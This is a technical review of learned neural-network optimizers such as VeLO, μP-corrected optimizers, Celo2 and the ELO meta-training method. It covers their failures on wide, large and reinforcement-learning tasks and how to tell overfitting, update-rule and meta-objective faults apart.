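Lan and colleagues also measured how much gradients changed while a conventional optimizer trained an agent on a grid game and while it trained a digit classifier. By the end of the agent's training, many gradients were exactly zero. Gradients in the last stage of training differed from those of the whole run almost five times as much for the agent as for the classifier. A learned optimizer for agents therefore has to handle a wider range of inputs within a single run. Its mistakes can also compound, because a badly trained agent collects less useful experience.

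Their own remedy, Optim4RL, didn't consistently beat conventional optimizers when Goldie and colleagues tested it, and on some tasks it made no progress in meta-training. However, Goldie's team set its learning rate by a rule of thumb because a proper search would have taken too much compute.

### Which failures outsiders have reproduced

The weakness in reinforcement learning is the best confirmed of VeLO's reported failures. Independent researchers have also reproduced its trouble with networks already trained by another optimizer. In another fine-tuning test by Kristiansen and colleagues, the released VeLO reached 84.4% accuracy in 2,500 steps, compared with 86.8% for the better of two versions of Adam. VeLO's 25-step runs ended with lower accuracy than its 10-step runs (54.5% against 58.4%), while both versions of Adam improved. This fits the idea that VeLO's first updates damage useful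 features, although these runs were also far shorter than the 200-step minimum in its meta-training.

VeLO's failure on molecular graphs did not recur in the Edinburgh tests, where it had the lowest training loss of the six optimizers. This is compatible with the developers' result, because VeLO had still beaten about half of their 20 Adam settings. But the Edinburgh result adds to the doubt that graphs themselves are the problem.

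The growing weights that had made many of the developers' 100-million-parameter language models diverge did not reappear either. The PyTorch version trained a model more than three times that size without weight decay, and adding weight decay didn't help. But that run used half as much text and may not have had the restriction that kept VeLO's layers from sharing information. VeLO also remained stable and competitive with Adam on ViT-L, although it had begun to fall behind at that size according to one account in the VeLO paper.

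These groups did not test VeLO's most serious failure, which occurs on models with more than 500 million weights. Janson and colleagues ran VeLO on a language model with a billion weights, but only to time its updates.

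## Generalizing to wider networks, 2024 to 2026

The models on which VeLO fell behind were both wider and deeper than most of its meta-training tasks, so those runs don't show how much width alone hurt performance. Thérien and colleagues studied width separately in work first posted in 2024 and published at ICLR in 2026. They adapted the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of scaling rules for hand-designed optimizers, to the 197-weight optimizer and to VeLO's architecture.

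### Why width alone can break an update rule

If a hidden unit receives the outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the layer before it, and the optimizer changes its weights by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the unit's total moves by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i x_i$$

Suppose each of the $n$ inputs has size 1 and every change has size $\delta$. If the signs of the changes match the signs of the inputs, all the terms are positive and the total moves by $n\delta$. Going from width 128 to width 4,096 then multiplies the movement by 32. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the typical movement is $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$, which grows by a factor of only 5.7 over the same increase in width.

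Real updates tend toward the aligned case. For a single training example, the gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by an error signal that all the unit's weights share, so a step against the gradient follows the pattern of the inputs. The starting weights, by contrast, are random, so their terms mostly cancel, and a common choice of variance, $1/n$, keeps the unit's total near 1 at any width. In the earlier example, a change of 0.001 per weight moved the total by 0.128 at width 128. At width 4,096, the same change moves it by about 4.1, several times the total's original size.

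Adam has the same problem, because its steps are about as long in a wide layer as in a narrow one. The best learning rate in standard networks depends on width, so people retune it. A frozen learned optimizer has no learning rate to retune, and its inputs carry little information about width. Gradients in a hidden layer shrink as the layer widens, but normalizing the per-weight network's inputs removes this difference. Some inputs to VeLO's LSTM change with the logarithm of the width until they reach a clipping limit, which may be why VeLO takes somewhat smaller steps on wider transformers.

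### The three corrections

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced the maximal update parametrization (μP), a way to tune Adam or SGD on a narrow network and reuse the settings on a wide one. Its rules keep each unit's summed input about the same size at any width and prevent the network's outputs from growing with width. They also let every layer change as much as it can without diverging, which is why the update is called maximal.

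The corrections depend on a layer's fan-in, the number of inputs to each of its units. In the input layer, fan-in is the size of the data, which stays fixed as the network widens. In hidden and output layers, it grows with the width. Thérien and colleagues apply the corrections to learned optimizers as follows:

| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Multiplier on the layer's output | Optimizer's update |
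|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/fan-in | 1 | Unchanged |
| Hidden | 1/fan-in | 1 | Divided by fan-in |
| Output | 1 | 1/fan-in | Unchanged |

For a hidden weight $w$ in a layer with fan-in $n$, the update becomes

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \frac{1}{n}\,\alpha\,\lambda_1 d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where $\alpha$ is VeLO's step-size signal for the block and equals 1 for the 197-weight optimizer.

The division cancels the factor of 32. Suppose the optimizer's output for each hidden weight is 0.128 before the division, at every width:

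| Width | Change per weight, standard | Movement of the total | Change per weight, μP | Movement of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.001 | 0.128 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.024 | 0.000125 | 0.128 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 4.096 | 0.00003125 | 0.128 |

The multiplier has the same effect in the output layer, where it reduces the sum of $n$ aligned changes of size $\delta$ from $n\delta$ to $\delta$.

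Thérien and colleagues started the output layer at zero, following advice from the earlier work on μP. VeLO's original update is proportional to the size of the block's weights, so a block of zeros would stay at zero. They removed that factor, so their formula differs from the one in the VeLO paper.

Two of the three corrections change the network being trained, so a user who swaps a μP optimizer into existing code also has to initialize the network differently and add the output multiplier. The corrections require no extra computation.

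### What the propositions assume

Thérien and colleagues state in two propositions, one for each optimizer architecture, that the three corrections are enough to produce a maximal update parametrization if the optimizee's weights and input data become aligned during training. Under that assumption, the law of large numbers applies to the $n$ terms in a unit's total. Their average settles at a fixed value, so their sum grows in proportion to $n$, and dividing by $n$ is the right correction.

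The proof first shows that, because the optimizer's inputs are normalized and clipped, its output stays about the same size as the network widens. It then checks the input, hidden and output layers in turn. Thérien and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is less detailed than the mathematics behind μP for Adam. It concerns the limit of very wide networks, and it shows how the size of an update scales, but not that the update lowers the loss.

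If the updates were not aligned with the inputs, μP would correct too much. In the example above, the typical movement would be about 0.011 at width 128 and 0.002 at width 4,096, so hidden layers in the wide network would learn too slowly. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) examined the alignment assumption for hand-designed optimizers. It found that standard networks with a suitable learning rate for each layer could also reuse their settings at other widths and outperformed μP. Thérien and colleagues consider it an open question which parametrization is best for meta-training.

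### Meta-training on three widths

Each meta-training task was to train a small image classifier for 1,000 steps on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The classifiers had three fully connected layers, 128, 512 or 1,024 units wide. Thérien and colleagues meta-trained each optimizer architecture twice on these tasks, once with μP and once with the standard parametrization. Both versions used the same amount of computation, about 100 GPU-hours each for the 197-weight optimizer and 250 for VeLO's architecture.

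Dividing the hidden updates by fan-in makes them much smaller, so the researchers searched for new meta-training settings for the 197-weight optimizer and raised the constant $\lambda_1$ from 0.001 to 0.01. The paper describes this search only for the μP version, so that version may have had a small advantage over the standard one.

The hand-designed baselines were AdamW and μAdam, which is Adam with the μP corrections. Thérien and colleagues tuned each one separately for five kinds of task, trying 504 settings for AdamW and 512 for μAdam. They did all the tuning on networks 1,024 units wide, in runs of 1,000 steps, and used the chosen settings at every other width. AdamW therefore used a learning rate tuned for width 1,024 even on networks eight times as wide. They list not retuning AdamW at each width as a limitation.

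The test suite had 35 tasks. Thirty-two used three-layer networks of varying width, up to 8,192 units for fully connected classifiers and 3,072 for vision transformers and language models. (One figure in the conference version labels the widest transformers 4,096, but its limitations section gives 3,072.) The other three used 16-layer networks. Every result is a training loss averaged over five runs.

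Meta-training on several widths helped the μP optimizer too. A version meta-trained only on networks of width 128 did worse than the version meta-trained on all three widths, both on wide classifiers and in runs of 5,000 steps. But the three-width version used about 13 times as much computation, so the variety of widths may not be the only reason it did better.

### Activations and losses as networks widen

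To check the scaling directly, Thérien and colleagues recorded how far the units' totals moved from their initial values during the first 500 steps of a run. With μP, the movement was similar at every width, for both the learned optimizers and μAdam. In standard networks, the totals blew up at the larger widths, immediately with Adam and noticeably later with the learned optimizers. The plots show a single run, but the pattern appeared in all the layers and matches the theory.

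On wider versions of the meta-training task, the μP optimizers reached a lower loss as the network grew, while the standard 197-weight optimizer diverged above width 2,048. At the largest widths, the researchers trained for 5,000 steps, five times as long as in meta-training. The μP optimizers clearly outperformed both hand-designed baselines on the two ImageNet classifiers and matched the better one on CIFAR-10. On the vision transformer and the language model, neither of which was used in meta-training, they beat or nearly matched the better baseline. The standard learned optimizers diverged within 1,000 steps on all of these tasks except the vision transformer, where they failed to reduce the loss.

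The table gives each optimizer's average rank among the six, over the five kinds of task, after 5,000 steps. A rank of 1 is best.

| Optimizer | Width 2,048 | Width 4,096 (transformers 3,072) | Largest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197-weight optimizer, μP | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| VeLO's architecture, μP | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| μAdam | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 197-weight optimizer, standard | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
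| VeLO's architecture, standard | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The gap between the μP and standard versions is large everywhere, but the μP versions' lead over the hand-designed optimizers is sometimes very small. At width 2,048, AdamW trails the μP version of VeLO's architecture by 0.2, or one place on one of the five tasks. AdamW's rank gets much worse in the last column. The transformers have the same width in the last two columns, so this drop comes entirely from the fully connected classifiers. AdamW's outdated learning rate is a likely reason. μAdam, whose settings should carry over to wider networks, keeps the same rank.

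Some of the standard versions' failures had little to do with width. On 64×64 ImageNet images, the standard 197-weight optimizer diverged at width 512, well inside its meta-training range. The larger images give the first layer four times as many inputs, so aligned weight changes could shift each unit's total four times as far. The theory doesn't explain why the μP version didn't diverge on these images, because μP doesn't rescale updates to the input layer. On CIFAR-10, where the images are no larger than in meta-training, the standard version of VeLO's architecture diverged even at small widths.

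A later test on residual networks shows the same thing more clearly. The table gives final training losses for the 197-weight optimizer:

| Width | Standard | μP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5.20 | 4.56 | 0.64 |
| 512 | 4.70 | 3.95 | 0.75 |
| 2,048 | 4.47 | 3.56 | 0.91 |

The μP version is far ahead at width 128, the smallest width in meta-training, and its lead grows by less than 50% as width increases sixteenfold to 2,048. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than better scaling to widths beyond the meta-training range. Held-out losses were close to training losses, so the μP version did not gain its advantage by overfitting.

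### Where the released VeLO still wins

Thérien and colleagues also compared their optimizers with the released VeLO, whose meta-training used tens of thousands of times as much computation. Both μP optimizers outperformed VeLO on the ImageNet classifier with 8,192 units per layer. They did worse than VeLO on the language model with a width of 3,072, though they still trained the model well.

They think VeLO won because the language model was nearly within its meta-training distribution, while the μP optimizers had been meta-trained only on image classifiers. The language model was similar in kind to VeLO's meta-training tasks but far larger than nearly all of them, since three standard transformer layers of that width, plus the word embeddings, have more than 400 million weights. The classifier comparison favored the μP optimizers, which were meta-trained on fully connected classifiers with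 up to 1,024 units, while VeLO's meta-training stopped at 128.

So correct scaling with width doesn't make up for a narrow range of meta-training tasks. In their conference slides, the researchers ask whether a broader range would close the gap. They also suggest that a μP version of VeLO might scale better on the very large models where the original struggled. That suggestion remains untested, because the language model in this comparison had somewhat fewer than the 500 million weights at which VeLO begins to fall behind.

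Much wider networks might need a further correction. Optimizers add tiny constants to some denominators to avoid dividing by zero, and these constants can start to affect the updates as hidden-layer gradients shrink with width. Thérien and colleagues did not have to rescale the constants at the widths they tried.

### Unexplained gains in depth and run length

The theory behind these corrections covers only width, but the μP optimizers also did better than the standard ones on networks with 16 layers, about five times as deep as those in meta-training. These networks were 1,024 units wide, a width used in meta-training. On the deep fully connected classifier, the standard 197-weight optimizer diverged immediately, while the μP version remained stable. The standard version of VeLO's architecture diverged on the deep vision transformer and the deep language model, but the μP version trained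 both.

The researchers then trained three-layer networks of the same width for 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training length. The loss fell steadily with both μP optimizers on all three networks. The better of the two standard optimizers made no progress on the vision transformer, became unstable on the language model and diverged after 8,000 steps on the ImageNet classifier.

The ImageNet classifier is the clearest case, because it is one of the meta-training tasks and only the run length changed. One possible cause is the step count, which the 197-weight optimizer receives in 11 forms. One of these, $\tanh(t/10{,}000)$, stays below 0.10 throughout a 1,000-step run but reaches 0.99 by step 25,000. However, the μP version receives the same inputs and remained stable, so unfamiliar time inputs can't be the whole explanation.

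Thérien and colleagues suspect that μP helps by keeping activations stable. In classifiers with 8 and 16 layers, the first layer's totals grew rapidly at the start of training under the standard 197-weight optimizer. Under the μP version, they changed about as much as in a three-layer network. In the long runs, the network's raw outputs grew at a steady rate with μP. With the standard optimizer, their growth rate changed after about 8,000 steps, and their size jumped at about 13,000. The researchers say they can't tell whether stable activations cause the better results or are only a symptom of them. Stabilizing the standard optimizer's activations in some other way would help to answer this, but they report no such experiment.

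Another possible explanation is that μP makes meta-training easier. At a fixed width, dividing by fan-in only multiplies the hidden updates by a constant, and a standard optimizer could learn the same reduction. But when it is meta-trained on widths 128, 512 and 1,024 together, it has to learn one rule for all three, and a step that suits the narrowest network may be eight times too long for the widest. With μP, one step length can suit all three, so the resulting rule may be better, including on deeper networks and in longer runs. This would also fit the residual-network results, where the μP version was already ahead at width 128. The researchers also trained single-width optimizers, which avoid this compromise and could help test the idea, but the depth and run-length experiments used only the three-width versions.

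Thérien and colleagues propose trying learned optimizers with CompleteP, a 2025 parametrization that aims to make settings carry over to deeper networks as well as wider ones. Huang and colleagues make a similar suggestion for their own optimizers, which they meta-trained on four tiny image tasks. These optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. Moudgil and colleagues instead normalize the updates to control their size.

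## Separating the step size and training for long runs, 2025 to 2026

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer, Celo2, only on tiny networks, then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Celo2 outperformed tuned AdamW, and VeLO failed on the same model, although the user has to choose Celo2's step size and VeLO sets its own. VeLO's developers had noted that its meta-training included very few large tasks, which could explain why it fell behind on large models. By that reasoning, Celo2 should have done even worse, because its meta-training included no large tasks at all.

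### Celo and its learned schedule

Celo2 is based on Celo, a 2025 optimizer that still set its own step size. Celo consisted of a per-weight update rule and a learned scheduler, which were meta-trained in separate stages, the rule first. If both parts are trained together, a bad score could be due to a poor direction or a poor step length, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Meta-training took 24 GPU-hours and, like Celo2's, used small classifiers of 8×8 images. It added variety to these few tasks with a form of Lv and colleagues' random scaling, which Celo's developers call task augmentation. Celo2's version multiplies all of a network's starting weights by one random factor.

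Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo beat tuned conventional optimizers on a range of tasks but did somewhat worse than the released VeLO, which is unsurprising because VeLO was meta-trained on nine families of task. Celo also failed on large-scale tasks, and they attribute this to its learned scheduler. A schedule that suits 8×8 images may not suit a large language model, even if the update directions do. Celo2 therefore learns only the update rule.

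### How Celo2 computes an update

Celo2's network has two hidden layers of eight units and outputs one number per weight. Its inputs are the weight's value, the current gradient and running averages of past gradients. Unlike VeLO, the network in the published code receives neither the step number nor the loss.

For a matrix of weights $p$, one step works as follows:

1. The network computes a raw update $d$ for every weight in the matrix.
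2. A procedure called Newton–Schulz orthogonalization turns $d$ into $O(d)$, which changes the layer about equally strongly in every direction.
3. The optimizer divides $O(d)$ by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, so that a typical entry has size 1.
4. It multiplies the result by the user's step size $\eta_t$ and subtracts it, along with a weight-decay term:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta_t\,\frac{O(d)}{\text{rms}(O(d))} - \eta_t \lambda\, p_t$$

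Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. In the supervised experiments, $\eta_t$ rose during the first few percent of the run and then fell along a cosine curve.

The orthogonalization comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Suppose the raw update stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1. Newton–Schulz first divides both by the overall size of the matrix, which gives about 1 and 0.01. It then replaces each stretch $s$ with

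$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

and repeats this five times. Both stretches end at about 0.70, so the rare direction now counts as much as the dominant one.

Dividing the network's outputs by their RMS size removes its control over step length. In a block of two weights, outputs of 3 and −4 become about 0.85 and −1.13, and so do outputs of 3,000 and −4,000. An unfamiliar gradient history can therefore still produce a step in a bad direction, but not an enormous one. The weight growth that destabilized one of VeLO's language models is also less likely to compound, because the length of Celo2's learned update doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

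Celo2 uses Adam for some weights, including the word embeddings in language models. A simpler variant, Celo2-base, uses the learned rule for every weight and skips the orthogonalization. It was also stable on a 124-million-weight language model, so the learned rule doesn't depend on Adam or orthogonalization for stability at that size. Adding them still lowered the loss, especially when the researchers also used them in meta-training.

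### Which changes helped

Moudgil and colleagues varied Celo2-base one feature at a time on a language model with 30 million weights, tuning the step size for each version:

| Version | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| Standard Celo2-base | 3.812 |
| Learned magnitude for each weight | 3.900 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Output normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Learned magnitude averaged over each block | 4.075 |
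| Four hidden units per layer | 4.128 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Task augmentation mattered most, which fits the 2017 finding that random scaling was RNNprop's most effective training trick. Normalizing the update helped only if it was also part of meta-training. Without normalization, the optimizer still trained the model, though less well, so a tuned step size may already provide much of the benefit. Clipping the update instead of normalizing it gave losses of 3.999 and 4.084, both worse than leaving the update unchanged.

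These experiments are less informative about what kept training stable at 1.3 billion weights, because the model was only a fortieth of that size. Language modelling also influenced the design through these experiments. Meta-training involved no text, but the researchers compared network sizes and averaging constants by how well the resulting optimizers trained this language model.

### Celo2 and VeLO on the same tasks

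The 1.3-billion-weight model followed GPT-3's design and trained on ten tokens per weight. Each batch held 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so training took about 12,400 steps, far fewer than the 200,000 in VeLO's longest meta-training runs. The researchers also used 32-bit numbers, which makes the rounding problem that VeLO's developers described much less likely. This failure is therefore better evidence that model size is a problem for VeLO than its earlier run at 8 billion weights, in which the layers couldn't share information. The researchers don't trace the failure to a more specific cause, such as growing weights or badly sized steps.

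Moudgil and colleagues describe this model as six orders of magnitude larger than Celo2's meta-training tasks. That is strong evidence against the idea that an optimizer must be meta-trained on large models to train them.

Celo2's lead over AdamW is less certain. Both optimizers keep a running average of squared gradients, and a constant sets how far back it reaches. The AdamW baseline used 0.999, while Celo2 used 0.95, the best of four values on the 30-million-weight model. With 0.999, Celo2's loss on that model was 0.08 higher. AdamW might also have done better with a lower constant, although it had the advantage of learning rates from earlier, larger searches.

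In a test of longer training, each optimizer trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times as many as the longest run in Celo2's meta-training but well within VeLO's range. Celo2 beat both AdamW and VeLO, and it reached VeLO's final loss on held-out images in about half the steps. All the optimizers began to overfit at about 66% held-out accuracy, so VeLO's held-out loss may have risen by the end of the run, which would make its final value easier to match. But Celo2 also reached 80% accuracy on the training images much sooner than the other optimizers, which overfitting can't explain.

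The longer run is not a record relative to meta-training length. Thérien and colleagues' μP optimizers had also kept improving for 25 times their meta-training length, and STAR had remained stable for almost a hundred times its own.

The Atari experiments trained agents on Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders using PPO, with five random seeds per game. Celo2 performed about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. Celo2's meta-training included no reinforcement learning, and it lacks the special inputs for it that Goldie and colleagues gave OPEN. Neither seems necessary to match AdamW on these games, though they may help an optimizer beat Adam, as OPEN did on simplified Atari games. AdamW's best learning rate was the highest one searched on all three games, so a higher one might have improved its results. The researchers say their AdamW results closely match previously reported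 ones.

### The step size goes back to the user

The best settings from these experiments show what Celo2 leaves to its user:

| Task | Celo2's peak step size | AdamW's peak step size |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 30 million weights | 0.000464 | 0.01976 |
| Language model, 124 million weights | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| Language model, 1.3 billion weights | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.000046 | 0.0001 |
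| Freeway | 0.000215 | 0.001 |
| Space Invaders | 0.000464 | 0.001 |
| Asterix | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Celo2's best step size was more than 20 times smaller for the largest language model than for the smallest. The frozen rule could not have made this adjustment, because normalization discards any change in the size of the rule's output. Width alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the largest model is only about five times as wide as the smallest, and dividing the updates by width, as μP does for hidden layers, would reduce them only about fivefold.

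Celo2 seems fairly tolerant of small errors in the step size. On the 30-million-weight model, it was stable at all seven step sizes between 0.00001 and 0.001, though the highest did worse than the second highest. On Space Invaders, the highest step size made training unstable. The paper doesn't report how the large language model would perform with the small model's best step size.

VeLO ran once on each task, while Celo2's results are the best from a search over seven step sizes. For language models, the search also covered three values of weight decay. This is a reasonable way to test whether a learned update rule can work on large models, since AdamW's results also come from a search. But as a test of whether Celo2 can replace VeLO, it favours Celo2, because VeLO's main attraction was that it needed no search.

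Celo2's meta-training takes 4.5 GPU-hours, far less computation than VeLO's. But its users have to tune a step size for each new model, much as they would for AdamW, and a few trial runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights would take much more computation than Celo2's meta-training.

Users can also pair Celo2 with any step-size schedule, as they can with Adam. Celo2 isn't given the planned run length, so it has no time inputs that could go out of range when someone extends a run.

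Moudgil and colleagues removed Celo's scheduler in Celo2, but they also normalized the updates and added orthogonalization, so comparing the two optimizers doesn't isolate the scheduler's role in Celo's failures. Testing Celo2 with the scheduler put back would separate the scheduler's effect from those of the other changes, but Moudgil and colleagues leave learning a general scheduler to future work.

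### How much does the learned part add?

One version of Muon provides a direct check because it shares nearly everything with Celo2. Both orthogonalize an update, normalize it and use Adam for the remaining weights. They differ in where the update comes from, which is a running average of the gradient in Muon and the network's output in Celo2.

Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 and Muon on the 124-million-weight language model. With the same scaling for both, Celo2 ended with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564. With its default scaling, Celo2 ended slightly behind, at 3.3679. Both versions of Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run.

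A final difference of 0.0005 is too small to count as a win. It is remarkable that a rule learned from 8×8 images can replace momentum in a language model without doing harm, but this result gives users little reason to choose Celo2, which stores four running averages per weight where Adam stores two. The orthogonalization also makes training take about 1.3 times as long as with Adam, though Muon slows training by a similar amount.

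### Why random restarts favour early steps

Celo2 was still meta-trained on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, each starting from random weights. Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes computation. Their method, ELO (Efficient Long-hOrizon learning), changes the meta-training procedure and can be applied to different optimizer designs.

Under the usual log-uniform distribution of run lengths, the share of runs that reach step $n$ is

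$$\frac{\ln(2000/n)}{\ln(2000/100)}$$

for any $n$ between 100 and 2,000. Every run passes through the first 100 steps, but only 23% reach step 1,000 and fewer than 4% reach step 1,800. About 58% of all the inner steps fall within the first 500.

The early steps are also easier to learn from, because few errors have accumulated and the meta-gradients are cleaner. Longer runs would cover more of the later steps, but every run would still repeat the beginning, and long runs can destabilize meta-training.

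### Restarting where training went wrong

ELO keeps a buffer containing one saved state from an earlier run. Each new run starts from that state with probability 0.8 and from random weights otherwise. The saved state includes the running total of perturbations that persistent evolution strategies (PES) needs to avoid truncation bias.

An earlier version of the paper chooses the state with a difficulty score. If $\ell_n$ is the loss at step $n$, the score is

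$$V_n = \max(0,\; V_{n-1} + \ell_n - \ell_{n-1})$$

and starts at zero. It measures how far the loss has risen above its lowest value so far in the run. Losses of 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.4, 1.9 and 1.6 give scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, so the fifth point is the hardest. The program saves the state from 50 steps before the hardest point, and the next run can then pass through the start of the trouble.

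A resumed run can supply the next saved state, so meta-training can gradually reach very late steps. The furthest step was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with a probability of 0.9. Reaching late steps is especially important for designs that take the step number as an input, because meta-training then includes the values that occur late in long runs.

Using the buffer alone made things worse. Early in meta-training, the optimizer couldn't yet produce reliable updates, but it spent most of its time in long, difficult runs. Its errors accumulated, the loss grew, and the meta-gradients became mostly noise.

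### Learning from a hand-designed optimizer

Huang and colleagues stabilized the process with their hand-designed teacher. At each step, the program mixes the teacher's update with the learned optimizer's:

$$\phi^{n+1} = \phi^n + (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{teacher}} + a\,\Delta_{\text{learned}}$$

The learned optimizer's share $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over meta-training. At $a = 0$, the teacher makes the whole update, so the optimizee's loss contains no information about the learned optimizer. The meta-objective therefore changes along with the mixture:

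$$L_{\text{meta}} = (1-a)\left(0.7\,L_{\text{dir}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{mag}}\right) + a\,L_{\text{task}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the optimizee's loss. $L_{\text{dir}}$ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the learned optimizer's update and the teacher's, and $L_{\text{mag}}$ is the difference between their lengths. If the teacher's update is (3, 4), a learned update of (6, 8) has a direction loss of 0 and a magnitude loss of 5. An update of (4, −3) is at right angles to the teacher's but has the same length, so its direction loss is 1 and its magnitude loss is 0. Keeping the two errors separate worked better than a single squared error, and matching the teacher's direction mattered more than matching its length. By the end, only the task loss remains, so the learned optimizer can improve on its teacher.

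The best teacher was an Adam-type optimizer for a plain per-weight network and Muon for Celo2, which also uses orthogonalization.

Removing parts of ELO showed that much of its improvement came from the teacher. With the teacher alone, meta-training was stable and the optimizer trained language models much better than before. Adding the buffer helped further, and the benefit grew later in the run.

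### Results with ELO

The plain per-weight network is a larger relative of the 197-weight optimizer, with 32 units in each hidden layer instead of 4. Huang and colleagues meta-trained it and Celo2 with and without ELO, always on the same four tiny image tasks. They also tried a curriculum that lengthened the runs gradually and alternated with imitation. The table gives accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs after 50,000 steps, averaged over three runs:

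| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Per-weight network | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Per-weight network, curriculum | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| Per-weight network, ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO raised the per-weight network's accuracy on the vision transformer by 43 percentage points without changing its architecture or meta-training tasks. Better meta-training was therefore enough to fix a weakness that had looked like a limit of the small network. Chen and colleagues had shown the same for the original LSTM optimizer in 2020.

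ELO adds much less to Celo2 on ImageNet, only 0.3 to 0.6 points. In an earlier version of the paper, the gains were 2.3 points on ResNet-50 and 1.4 on the vision transformer, because plain Celo2 scored only 74.0% and 75.0%. Its higher scores in the later version probably reflect better tuning rather than chance, since repeated runs differ by only about 0.1 points.

Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was ahead at 1.3 billion. The three training runs were almost the same length, between 18,300 and 19,300 steps, so longer training can't explain the change. Model size is the more likely reason, though the settings may have contributed. The researchers chose every optimizer's weight decay and ELO's resume probability of 0.8 on the 124-million-weight model. On a small image classifier, a resume probability of 0.1 had worked better.

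Muon's lead also limits what can be concluded from Celo2's success at 1.3 billion weights, because Moudgil and colleagues had compared Celo2 with AdamW and VeLO at that size, but with Muon only at 124 million.

ELO increased Celo2's meta-training time on an H100 chip by about a quarter, from 5 hours 11 minutes to 6 hours 25 minutes. Optimizers trained with ELO still depended on tuning, unlike VeLO. Every learned optimizer in these tests used a cosine schedule and the best of seven step sizes, even the per-weight network, which has its own learned magnitude.

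### Long runs without long meta-training

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a newer learned optimizer that keeps six slots of gradient history. Meta-training involved only 160 steps, but the optimizer then worked on unfamiliar language tasks for 100,000 steps, 625 times as many. If other groups can reproduce this, a learned optimizer may not need meta-training runs that reach late steps, as ELO's do, to work at those steps.

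By default, this optimizer also leaves some of the network, the embeddings and the output layer, to another method. It still converged when used for all the weights, and sometimes beat the baselines. It also did well on small graph networks, which were not part of its meta-training. On Cora, a standard graph dataset, it reached a lower training loss than Adam for the same computation, including its own overhead. It also beat Adam on a six-block vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, though that model is far smaller than the billion-weight language models on which VeLO failed.

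## Which level the failure belongs to

A bad result with a learned optimizer can come from the optimizee, the frozen update rule or the meta-objective, and each needs a different remedy. Stronger image distortions can keep an optimizee from overfitting, but they won't stop a run from diverging. A more stable rule won't help a user who is unhappy with the loss halfway through the run.

### Telling the faults apart

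An optimizee that overfits reaches a training loss about as low as it would with a tuned conventional optimizer, but its held-out loss is worse.

If the training loss itself ends well above the baseline's, or grows without limit, the update rule has failed. This comparison is fair only at the final step the user declared, because VeLO makes much of its progress near the end of training.

The failure belongs to the meta-objective when the learned optimizer does well on the quantity it was meta-trained to improve but badly on the one the user cares about. VeLO was meta-trained to minimize the training loss at the last step, but the user may care more about the loss halfway through, the time needed to reach a target, or an agent's reward.

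Thérien and colleagues divide the difficulties differently, into unseen tasks, runs longer than those in meta-training, and optimizees that overfit. A rule can fail on unseen tasks or in long runs, and a high training loss is the sign of failure in both. Their list doesn't include the case where a rule succeeds on the wrong score.

These tests sort the main cases as follows:

| Case | Observation | Likely fault |
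|---|---|---|
| VeLO on ResNet-50, developers' tests | Training loss about equal to Adam's, held-out loss much worse | Overfitting |
| VeLO on the graph network for crystals | Training loss below Adam's, test results worse | Overfitting |
| VeLO on the language model with 8 billion weights | Training loss above an untuned baseline's | Update rule |
| Learned optimizers without μP on very wide networks | Training loss diverges | Update rule |
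| VeLO on Ant with evolution strategies | The robot stands still, although its reward was the objective | Update rule |
| VeLO runs that plateau and then recover | Poor loss mid-run, good loss at the end | Meta-objective |
| VeLO on Ant with PPO | Low reward, which can occur even with a low loss | Unclear without the loss |

The faults can overlap. Meta-training selected VeLO for low training loss, so when VeLO overfits, the meta-objective may be partly responsible.

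### Good training loss, poor held-out results

ResNet-50 is an example of this overlap. Metz and colleagues suspect the limited image distortions, but Adam trained on the same images, so these can't be the whole explanation. Adam's settings came from ranges meant to give good held-out results, while VeLO's meta-objective did not include held-out data.

But a training-loss objective doesn't always lead to overfitting. On four other workloads in the same set of tests, VeLO matched or beat Adam on held-out data. The meta-objective didn't select for or against generalization, which varied with the workload.

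On the graph network for crystals, VeLO reached a low training loss but did worse than Adam on the test set. Metz and colleagues fixed this by clipping the gradients before passing them to VeLO, scaling any gradient with an overall length above 0.01 down to 0.01. With clipping, VeLO did better than Adam on the test set as well.

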